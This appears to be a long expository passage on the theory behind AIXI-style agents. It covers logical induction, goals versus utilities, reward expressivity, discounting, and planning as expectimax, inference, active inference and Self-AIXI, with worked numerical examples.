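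Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took the opposite course in *Logical Induction* (2016) and dropped the requirement that beliefs be coherent at every finite time to get an algorithm. They treat the agent's probability for a sentence on day $n$ as the market price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. They adapt the Dutch book argument by limiting the bookmaker's computation. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

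Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it considers a few more traders, limits their budgets and searches for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. They derived many properties from the criterion. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every provable sentence gets probability 1. If an efficient program lists theorems, the agent learns to give them high probability around the time they appear on the list, even if their proofs are too long to find by then. For late digits of π, the agent learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10 percent if no efficient method predicts the digits better, because a trader could grow rich by selling if the price of a 7 stayed at 30 cents over thousands of digits.

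These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the algorithm is much too slow for practical use. There is no general way to compute how long the probability of a given sentence will take to settle. Such a bound would make the limiting probabilities computable, and one could use them to decide which sentences are consistent, a problem Alonzo Church proved unsolvable in 1936. Logical inductors also violate Gaifman's condition. If Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, is consistent, it proves every instance of the sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it does not prove the sentence itself, and a logical inductor that works from these axioms never becomes certain of it.

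## Goals and utility maximisation

A classical planning program starts from a description of the world, a list of available actions and a goal, which is a condition such as "the parcels are at the depot". Any sequence of actions that makes the condition true counts as a solution, and all solutions count as equally good. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) reviews the proceedings of three planning conferences from 1992 to 1996 and reports that 55 of 67 papers with a planning algorithm defined success in this way. AIXI has rewards instead of a goal, so whether it covers goal-directed AI depends on whether a sum of rewards can express a goal of this kind.

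### From goals to rewards

The simplest way to translate a goal into rewards is to have the environment give a reward of 1 in the last cycle if the goal holds at that point, and 0 in all other cases. A policy's value is then the probability that the goal holds at the end. AIμ finds a plan that is certain to reach the goal if one exists, and otherwise follows the policy most likely to reach it. Classical planning problems are therefore a special case of the problems AIμ solves.

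Small changes in how a goal is translated into rewards can change the agent's behaviour. An agent that receives a reward of 1 in every cycle in which the goal holds will hurry to reach it and then stay. An agent that receives 1 each time it reaches the goal may leave in order to come back. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and adds a reward for every improvement on the previous day's time. The runner collects the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged only if they are differences of potentials, meaning changes in a fixed score for each state, so that an agent that loses progress also loses the extra reward it received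 for making it.

A detector also has to check whether the goal holds and send the reward. The agent maximises the probability of receiving the reward, which equals the probability of achieving the goal only if the detector is reliable.

### The utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s why an agent with consistent preferences should behave as if it assigned numbers to outcomes and maximised their average. Their theory concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. $A\succsim B$ means that the agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$, and $A\sim B$ means that it is indifferent between them. The theory has four axioms.

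| Axiom | Condition for all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ |
|---|---|
| Completeness | $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$, or both |
| Transitivity | If $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$ |
| Independence | $A\succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$, for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If $A\succsim B\succsim C$, then some probability $p$ makes $pA+(1-p)C\sim B$ |

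The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$A\succsim B\iff \sum_o A(o)\,u(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o B(o)\,u(o),$$

where $A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $A$. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

The continuity axiom makes it possible to assign each outcome a numerical utility. Suppose someone likes chocolate best and apples least, and finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of chocolate with an apple otherwise. If chocolate has a utility of 1 and an apple 0, the banana has a utility of 0.7. Under the independence axiom, replacing the banana with this gamble in any larger lottery makes the lottery no better or worse. A fair coin toss between a banana and an apple is therefore as good as a 35% chance of chocolate with an apple otherwise. In the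 same way, every lottery is equivalent to some probability of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in AIμ. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. These preferences are between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Someone who would rather receive $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry must consider rain more probable. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility under a single probability distribution.

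In AIXI's case, the states are the programs that might be generating the environment, and the acts are policies, because a program and a policy together determine a history. Savage's theorem gives the agent a reason to have some prior over programs, but not specifically the universal one. The theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over acts that no policy could carry out, such as an act that leads to the same history in every environment.

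### What a yes-or-no goal leaves out

Suppose a robot has to get ten parcels to a depot by noon and can choose among four plans. The last column of the table uses a finer utility, in which each parcel adds 0.1 if it arrives on time and 0.09 if five minutes late, and each litre of fuel used subtracts 0.01.

| Plan | Probability of all ten by noon | What happens otherwise | Fuel (litres) | Expected finer utility |
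|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Nothing arrives | 20 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | Nine arrive on time | 20 | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.775 |
| C | 0.70 | All ten arrive five minutes late | 20 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.77 |
| D | 0.79 | Nothing arrives | 5 | 0.79 − 0.05 = 0.74 |

If complete success has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, the robot picks plan A, which is the worst of the four under the finer utility. Under the yes-or-no goal, the nine parcels in plan B have no value, the five-minute delay in plan C counts as total failure, and the 15 litres of fuel that plan D saves make no difference.

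Haddawy and Hanks proved that two-valued utility functions are the only ones for which a higher probability of reaching the goal always means a higher expected utility. If two successful outcomes differ in utility, one plan can lead to the worse outcome slightly more often than another plan leads to the better one. The first plan is then more likely to succeed but has a lower expected utility.

None of this is difficult for AIμ, because the environment can give a reward of 0.1 for each parcel and subtract 0.01 for each litre. But the designer has to find these numbers, because a goal alone doesn't specify them.

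### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

If goals are too crude to be utilities, one can still ask what information about preferences they convey. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, discuss a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without, for example if the monkey slips on a peel or if it wins the state lottery only in the outcome without bananas. Wellman and Doyle therefore define a goal as a proposition that the agent prefers to its opposite when everything else stays the same. In symbols, γ is a goal if, for every way $w$ of fixing the other features of the outcome,

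$$(\gamma,w)\succsim(\neg\gamma,w).$$

On this definition, whether something is a goal can depend on how one describes the outcomes. For someone who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but dislikes wearing one indoors, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, but staying dry may be.

The definition also leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. It ranks one outcome above another only if the first satisfies every goal that the second does and the two agree in all features that the goals leave out. If the monkey can have either bananas or a dry place to sleep, the goals "bananas" and "dry" don't determine the choice. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action.

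Their analysis also applies to the common planning technique of splitting a goal into parts and working on each. Even if "A and B" is a goal, A alone may not be. For example, most people would like to wear two shoes but would rather wear none than one. A planner that treats each shoe as a separate goal can produce a result its user likes less than the starting point.

Haddawy and Hanks keep the goals but attach numbers to them. In the simplest version of their model, the utility of a complete course of events $c$ is a weighted sum of one utility for each goal and one for the resources used:

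$$U(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,U_i(c)+k_R\,U_R(c)$$

Each $U_i$ can allow partial success and late delivery. In one example, a grower can deliver up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour from 8 a.m. to midnight. A full delivery adds 0.1 to the utility at any hour until noon. At 1 p.m. it adds 12/156, or about 0.08, falling steadily to 1/156 at midnight. The weighted sum assumes that the value of one goal doesn't depend on the others. "Have the truck fuelled" and "have the truck loaded" violate this assumption if either is useless without the other, in which case the designer has to combine them into one goal.

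An explicit goal also helps a planner search, because the planner can work backwards from "the truck is at the depot" to the actions that achieve it. With an arbitrary utility function, it may have to generate complete plans and compare them. *Utility-Directed Planning* describes a planner that kept this backward reasoning while allowing for soft deadlines and the cost of resources. Wellman and Doyle add that adopting a goal involves some commitment to pursuing it, which narrows what the planner has to consider. AIXI's rewards can reproduce the preferences that a goal expresses, but AIXI has no counterpart to the goal's role in guiding search.

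### Hutter's premise

Hutter opens the 2003 paper with a list of facets of intelligence, including creativity, induction and language processing. He states that one can formulate most, if not all, known facets as maximising some utility function, and infers that it is enough to study goal-driven AI. He supports this by translating specific problems into reward problems. In binary sequence prediction, for instance, the environment gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit. The expected reward over $m$ cycles is then $m$ minus the expected number of errors, so the agent with the highest expected reward is also the best predictor.

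As a claim about what one can write down, the premise is very weak, because any given behaviour is optimal under some reward. It has more content if people can specify the utility without first specifying the behaviour. They can do this for prediction, chess and route-finding, which have agreed scoring methods, but creativity has none. A reward for novelty or for a jury's approval would be based on a theory of creativity that might be wrong.

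Hutter says that outside special cases we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. AIXI handles the unknown environment with the mixture ξ, but leaves the unknown utility function to whoever provides the rewards.

### What a reward signal can express

Hutter's premise is closely related to Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is true.

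They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. If these satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility $u(h)$ for every history $h$, and one can define the reward for a further step $t$ as the change in utility:

$$r(t\mid h)=u(ht)-u(h)$$

If each reward is the change in utility since the previous step, the rewards along a history add up to its final utility minus that of the empty history, so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility. This construction fits AIXI well because each reward in its environments can depend on the whole history. However, the utility must be computable for the rewards to come from a computable environment.

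Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn behaviour from rewards that must be Markov, meaning that they depend only on the latest step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks in finite environments cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states.

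To see why this fails, suppose either action takes the agent to the other state. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the total discounted reward the agent collects in the left state with action 1 or 2, and define $R_1$ and $R_2$ likewise for the right state. The acceptable policies have values $L_1+R_2$ and $L_2+R_1$, and the unacceptable ones have $L_1+R_1$ and $L_2+R_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones.

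A more natural example of a task that no Markov reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. A reward that also depends on the previous move can express it. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible tasks under nearly all conditions. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists.

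Another of their results matters more for an agent that doesn't know its environment. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable Markov reward, but no single reward function works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will operate before choosing the reward.

Bowling and colleagues identified the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible. They call it temporal γ-indifference. For every step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all distributions $A$ and $B$ over histories,

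$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $t\cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. In terms of utilities, this means that

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility of the form $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$. The two-state task violates the fifth axiom because the better action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first.

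Other goals violate the original four axioms. Suppose a planner must maximise average reward while using no more than 10 litres of fuel on average. Plan A has a reward of 5 and uses 10 litres, and plan B has a reward of 8 and uses 12, so the planner must choose A. If a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and staying at home, with no reward and no fuel use, the averages halve. Both plans are then within the budget, and B is better, with an average reward of 4 rather than 2.5. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. One can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each litre used, but this is a different goal from staying within a budget.

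More recent work has looked beyond a single Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some reward with several components. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function on whole histories and proved that an optimal policy exists whenever this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make only a small difference. Abel and Ho list ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including average reward, constraints and formulas of temporal logic (conditions on the order of events).

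### The case against a single utility

Completeness is perhaps the least plausible of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on the difficulty of comparing justice with mercy. Someone may find neither of two careers better than the other. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year in one career would make them prefer it, and often it doesn't. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out incomparable goals.

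The best reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences must still act. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under mild conditions, there is a utility function that agrees with every preference such an agent has. An agent that maximises it never picks an option when it prefers another available one. This justifies using a utility function to choose actions, but the function also ranks options that the agent couldn't compare, and another function would rank them differently.

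Strict priorities conflict with continuity. *GUBS*, by Freire and Delgado, describes a criterion for planning under uncertainty that first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and considers cost only to break ties. In the parcel example, it ranks plan A above plan D whatever the price of fuel. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), studies an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. If one safe outcome is better than another, mixing the better one with any chance of disaster makes it worse than the other. There is therefore no probability of disaster at which the two are equally good, although continuity requires one.

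Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity the other three axioms still lead to expected utility, but the utility of each outcome is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares the first numbers and goes on to the next only if the first are equal, and so on down the list. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to sequences of events, with lists of numbers as rewards and matrices in place of discount factors. Optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards.

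A defender of single-number utility can reply that, in a known environment with finitely many policies, a large enough weight on the first priority gives the same choice. Choosing plan A over plan D gains the robot 0.01 in probability and loses it 0.15 in fuel, so it prefers plan A only if it values the goal at more than 15 times the current value. But the necessary weight depends on the environment. If the probabilities differed by only 0.0001, it would have to exceed 1,500.

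The other reply is that strict priorities may be a poor description of what people want. A delivery robot that gave safety strict priority over deliveries, for example, might never leave the garage. AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment, including some in which an apparently harmless action is disastrous. Two actions would therefore almost never have exactly the same probability of disaster, so the second priority would hardly ever matter.

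Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that people and organisations satisfice rather than maximise utility. They set a level that counts as good enough and take the first option that reaches it. If all the options that reach the level are equally good, satisficing is the same as maximising a two-valued utility, with one value for those options and a lower value for the rest. If some of them are better than others, the level is a rule for when to stop searching, and utility theory can sometimes explain that rule.

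Suppose a house seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each further week costs 2. If the seller has an offer of 80, next week's offer has a 20% chance of being higher, and a higher offer would be better by 10 on average. The expected gain from waiting a week is therefore 2, the same as the cost. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least 80, which is a satisficing rule derived from maximisation.

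The seller in this example knows the distribution of offers and has done the calculation. Simon argued that real agents often lack the information and computing power to do this. Wellman and Doyle accept these limits but apply them to the decision procedure, and keep utility theory as the account of what the agent wants. This is a good answer about goals, but it leaves open which procedure to use, which depends on how much time and computation deliberation takes.

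### The choice of horizon and discount

The axioms do not fix how much an agent discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten cycles. With a discount factor of 0.9 per cycle, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent takes the 1. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth about 1.20, so the agent waits. Both agents are consistent. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues guarantees that a discount function exists for suitable preferences, but which function it is depends on those preferences.

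Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI. A fixed lifetime is suitable if the designer knows how long the agent will run. A constant discount factor γ replaces the lifetime with another arbitrary time scale, of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles. Weighting cycle $k$ by a power of $1/k$ avoids a fixed scale, because the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter compares this to human planning, since people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than the next $k$ years. He favours the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, which makes the agent more farsighted than any computable horizon would. A designer who wants a less patient agent can then make the rewards themselves shrink over time.

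Removing the horizon altogether can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter describes an agent that may take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and is rewarded only on holidays. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and then take 100 off. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, so in the limit it works forever and earns nothing. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn more. Maximising the average reward per cycle doesn't solve the general problem, because the long-run average may not exist, and when it does, it is unaffected by any finite period of bad behaviour.

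Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example in which no optimal policy exists. The agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth $1-1/n$ in cycle $n$. Claiming it one cycle later is always better, but never claiming it earns nothing. Their continuity condition excludes this utility function. The condition concerns changes in the distant future, whereas the continuity axiom concerns changes in probability. Many discounts satisfy the condition, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

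The agent's preferences should also be consistent from one cycle to the next. Suppose a prize is worth $n$ if claimed in cycle $n$, and the agent always counts only the next ten cycles. In every cycle it plans to claim the prize in the last of those ten, so it never claims it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) rules out such conflicts with an axiom that requires the agent's current preferences to agree with its later ones once the next state is known. Preferences that satisfy the axiom can still differ in how they weigh time and risk, and these weights may depend on the agent's history.

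## Planning as maximising expected reward

An agent with a reward function and a horizon still has to work out what to do. AIXI uses expectimax for this. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) names stochastic planning as one of AIXI's two key elements, along with universal learning. Classical AI planning programs look quite different from expectimax but solve a restricted version of the same problem.

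### From a classical planner to Bellman's equation

Classical planning assumes that the world is fully known and that nothing happens by chance. A state is a set of facts, such as "truck at depot" and "parcel at farm". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. "Drive to the farm" requires the truck to be at the depot and moves it to the farm. "Load" requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same place. If the goal is "parcel at depot", one solution is to drive to the farm, load, drive back and unload.

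In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action determine only the probabilities of the next state and reward. A classical planning problem can be written as an MDP in which an action leads with probability 1 to the state its effects describe if its preconditions are met, and changes nothing otherwise. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if the goal holds.

An MDP is in turn a special case of the environments that AIμ can handle. The agent's observation is the state itself, and μ ignores everything in the history except the latest state and action. Bellman's equation then follows from expectimax by working backwards. With no steps left, every history has a value of 0. Suppose that with $n-1$ steps left the value depends only on the current state. One step earlier, the agent compares averages of rewards and later values, and the current state fixes all the probabilities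 in these averages. The value with $n$ steps left therefore also depends only on the state:

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+V_{n-1}(s')\bigr],\qquad V_0(s)=0$$

With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a full expectimax tree has 40²⁰, or about 10³², branches. Solving the same problem with Bellman's equation takes only a table of 200 values, each computed with 40 multiplications.

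In general, AIμ cannot reuse values in this way because its states are complete histories, which never recur. Hutter sees no obvious universal measure of similarity for grouping these histories. The planning problem becomes smaller if the environment consists of independent episodes, such as a series of chess games. The best action then depends only on the current episode, so extending the horizon beyond its end does not change that action.

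Hutter proved in 2014 that one can map any environment onto an MDP whose optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the original environment. Kim and Lee note that this theorem doesn't show how an agent could learn the mapping.

### Action sequences and policies

A classical planner outputs a fixed sequence of actions, whereas expectimax finds a policy, which can choose each action based on what has happened so far. In a world without chance the difference doesn't matter, because a planner that knows the starting state can predict every later observation. When outcomes depend on chance, being able to adapt later actions can change even which first action is best.

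Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or a gamble. In the gamble, a fair coin leads to a left or a right state, and the agent sees which. It then earns 1 if it chooses action L in the left state or action R in the right state, and 0 otherwise. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The gamble's value to each kind of planner is

$$\text{policy: }\ \tfrac12\max_a r(\text{left},a)+\tfrac12\max_a r(\text{right},a)=1$$

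$$\text{fixed sequence: }\ \max_a\bigl[\tfrac12\,r(\text{left},a)+\tfrac12\,r(\text{right},a)\bigr]=0.5$$

An agent that plans with policies takes the gamble, and one that plans with fixed sequences takes the sure 0.6.

A common remedy is to replan after every observation. An agent that did this would choose correctly in the left or right state, but it never reaches either one, because at the first step it still values the gamble as if it couldn't react to what it observes.

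### Planning to gather information

In the gamble, the agent knows all the probabilities. If it doesn't know its environment, its actions also affect what it learns. Hutter illustrates this with function minimisation, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an input and tries to keep the function's values low. The inputs are 0 and 1 and the possible values are 1 to 4, so there are 16 functions, all equally likely. The agent has tried input 0 and seen that $f(0)=2$.

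The expected value of $f(1)$ is 2.5, which is worse than 2. An agent that minimises only the next value therefore chooses 0 again. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same choice in the next cycle and never tries 1.

An agent that minimises the sum of all remaining values compares staying with input 0 to trying input 1. With $n$ steps left, staying with input 0 gives a sum of $2n$. Trying input 1 gives a value of 2.5 on average in the first step, after which the agent can use whichever input is better. There is a 1/4 chance that $f(1)$ is 1; otherwise the agent does best to return to input 0, which gives 2. Each later value is therefore 1.75 on average, and the expected sum is $2.5+1.75(n-1)$.

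| Steps left | Stay with input 0 | Try input 1 once, then use the better input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.25 |

Trying the unknown input, input 1, is worthwhile when more than three steps are left. This threshold depends on what counts as success. If only the last value counts, trying input 1 is worthwhile with two steps left, because the agent can still go back. If only the lowest value found counts, it is worthwhile even in the last step.

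The agent explores here because it plans over beliefs as well as over outcomes. Let $b$ be its probability distribution over the possible environments and their current states, and let $b'$ be the updated distribution after action $a$, observation $o$ and reward $r$. Then

$$V_n(b)=\max_a\sum_{o,r}P(o,r\mid b,a)\,\bigl[r+V_{n-1}(b')\bigr]$$

This is Bellman's equation with beliefs in place of states. It is the standard way to plan in a partially observable MDP, where the agent doesn't see the state directly. AIXI does the same implicitly, since the history determines its beliefs.

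Hutter proved that a version of the function minimiser with simplicity-based weights never stops searching. If the horizon is long enough, it tries every input in a finite set and infinitely many in an infinite one. He expects it to balance exploration and exploitation optimally but has no rigorous results on how good its guesses are.

Sequence prediction does not require planning. The agent sees the same next symbol whatever it guesses, so the best immediate guess is also the best in the long run. Hutter concluded in 2000 that active problems such as game playing and optimisation cannot be reduced to induction.

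### Is planning a kind of inference?

Research on "planning as inference" attempts a similar reduction by treating success as something the agent has already observed and inferring which actions probably led to it. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers used this phrase for several different kinds of inference, and that none of the usual ones is the same as planning.

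The gamble shows the problem if we replace the sure reward of 0.6 with a 60% chance of success, so that every outcome is a success or a failure. MAP inference finds the single most probable successful course of events. Marginal inference averages over everything, including the agent's own later actions. Marginal MAP inference averages over chance events and picks the best sequence of actions.

| Type of inference | Chance events | The agent's actions | Value of the gamble |
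|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | Picks the most favourable course | Picks the best | 0.5 |
| Marginal, with random actions | Averages | Averages | 0.5 |
| Marginal MAP | Averages | Picks the best fixed sequence | 0.5 |
| Planning | Averages | Picks the best policy | 1 |

The three usual types of inference all select the 60% chance. MAP inference can also select the action less likely to succeed. If one action can succeed in three different ways with a probability of 0.3 each, and another in only one way with a probability of 0.5, MAP inference selects the second, although the first succeeds 90% of the time. Marginal inference undervalues any action that needs the right follow-up. If success requires one particular second action out of ten, it assigns the first action a value of 0.1, as if the agent would later choose at random.

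Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expressed all these types as versions of one optimisation problem. One looks for a distribution $q$ over future states $x_t$ and actions $a_t$ that makes reward high and fits the known dynamics $P$. Each type adds a different entropy term, where entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For planning, the entropy term covers only the environment's transitions, and the quantity to maximise becomes

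$$\mathbf{E}_q[\text{total reward}]-\frac1\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,P)$$

Here $D(q\,\|\,P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the transitions in $q$ and the real ones, summed over all steps. The parameter λ controls how optimistic the agent can be about the transitions. With a large λ, it can gain by assuming that favourable transitions are more likely than they are, which makes it risk-seeking. As λ approaches 0, the penalty for any departure from the real dynamics grows without bound, and the objective reduces to ordinary expected reward.

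Marginal inference adds another term, $\frac1\lambda\sum_t H_q(a_t\mid x_t)$, which is a bonus for unpredictable actions. It therefore exactly solves a different problem, maximum-entropy planning, in which the agent's objective includes both reward and variety in its own behaviour.

So planning is inference only in a broad sense. The maximisation over policies remains, as part of the entropy term. For an ordinary MDP, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' algorithm performs the same calculations as Bellman's equation. The benefit is that approximate inference methods can be used when the state space is too large for a table.

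The analysis also shows when the older methods are good enough. If the environment is deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value. If it is stochastic, marginal MAP is at least as accurate as the other common types of inference, but it looks for the best fixed sequence of actions, which can be harder to find than the best policy. It is NP-hard (at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem) even in an ordinary MDP, where planning is easy.

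Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. Their own method, value belief propagation, is approximate and passes local estimates between neighbouring variables until the estimates stop changing. It still chose better actions than exact versions of all the usual types of inference when the dynamics were very random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when there was little randomness.

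In a separate test, an agent could give up reward to make its environment more predictable. The new method relied on reacting instead and earned a reward of 1. A marginal MAP planner gave up reward for predictability and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step.

The last test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition. The new method roughly matched the best existing planner in the four that were almost deterministic, and it clearly beat the marginal MAP planner in the other two. None of the six was as random as the synthetic problems where the new method's advantage was greatest.

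### Active inference and the value of information

Active inference is a neuroscience theory, associated with Karl Friston, in which perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity called free energy. Plans are evaluated by their expected free energy, which has three parts. Risk measures how far the agent expects to end up from its preferred states. Ambiguity measures how noisy its observations will be in the states it expects to reach. Novelty measures how much it will learn about unknown features of the environment, and higher novelty makes a plan preferable.

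de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, showed that standard inference produces this behaviour if one adds suitable priors to the agent's model. One prior favours preferred states, and three "epistemic" priors favour informative plans. The epistemic priors are unusual in that they depend on the distribution that the inference is supposed to find.

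In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) rewrote a refined version of these priors as entropy terms and found that planning also requires the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Without it, the agent can count on lucky outcomes that no policy could bring about.

Nuijten and colleagues compared five methods in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes each. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes and can permanently switch its sensors to a more accurate mode. In RockSample, it can use a time step to get a noisy reading of whether a rock is valuable. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its senses more accurate for one step only.

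| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With a correction for risk as well | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier heuristic without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, only the agent using the full method checked any rocks. The other agents went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. The planning correction alone made little difference in any of the three worlds.

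The planners in this comparison update their beliefs about the layout from real observations but hold them fixed while planning, so their plans don't account for how a reading would change later choices. The results therefore don't show that every agent needs a novelty term in addition to reward. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and sampling it earns 1 if it is good and −2 if it is bad. Sampling without a check has an expected reward of −0.5. After a reliable check, the agent samples only if the rock is good, so checking first has an expected reward of 0.5, minus any reward lost to the extra time step. An agent that plans over beliefs includes this gain in its expected reward, as the function minimiser does. The novelty term is a substitute for such planning, which often takes too much computation.

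### Replacing lookahead with self-prediction

A different line of work keeps the maximisation but applies it to one step only. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a mixture ξ over environments. It also has a mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions from its past behaviour. After history $h$ it takes the action

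$$a=\arg\max_{a}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

AIXI assumes that it will act optimally at every later step, so it has to work out the optimal actions. Self-AIXI only has to estimate the consequences of its usual behaviour. Its chosen action is at least as good as this behaviour, and once ζ has learned to predict the improved action, the agent can improve on that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

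Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall in value relative to AIXI goes to 0 over time. The proof requires the policy mixture to include the agent's own policy. It also requires an assumption about actions the agent doesn't take, and an example shows why this assumption is needed.

In each round, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.3 or open a door. Behind the door, it can take a prize worth 1 or leave with nothing. Suppose ζ predicts that the agent would take the prize with probability 0.2. Opening the door then appears to be worth 0.2, so the agent takes the safe reward. The agent would certainly take the prize if it opened the door, but it never does, so ζ's prediction is never corrected. AIXI would open the door immediately if it knew about the prize, because expectimax also maximises over the second action.

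Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its expected shortfall must not be much larger after the worst available action than after the action it takes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this holds apart from some exotic counterexamples.

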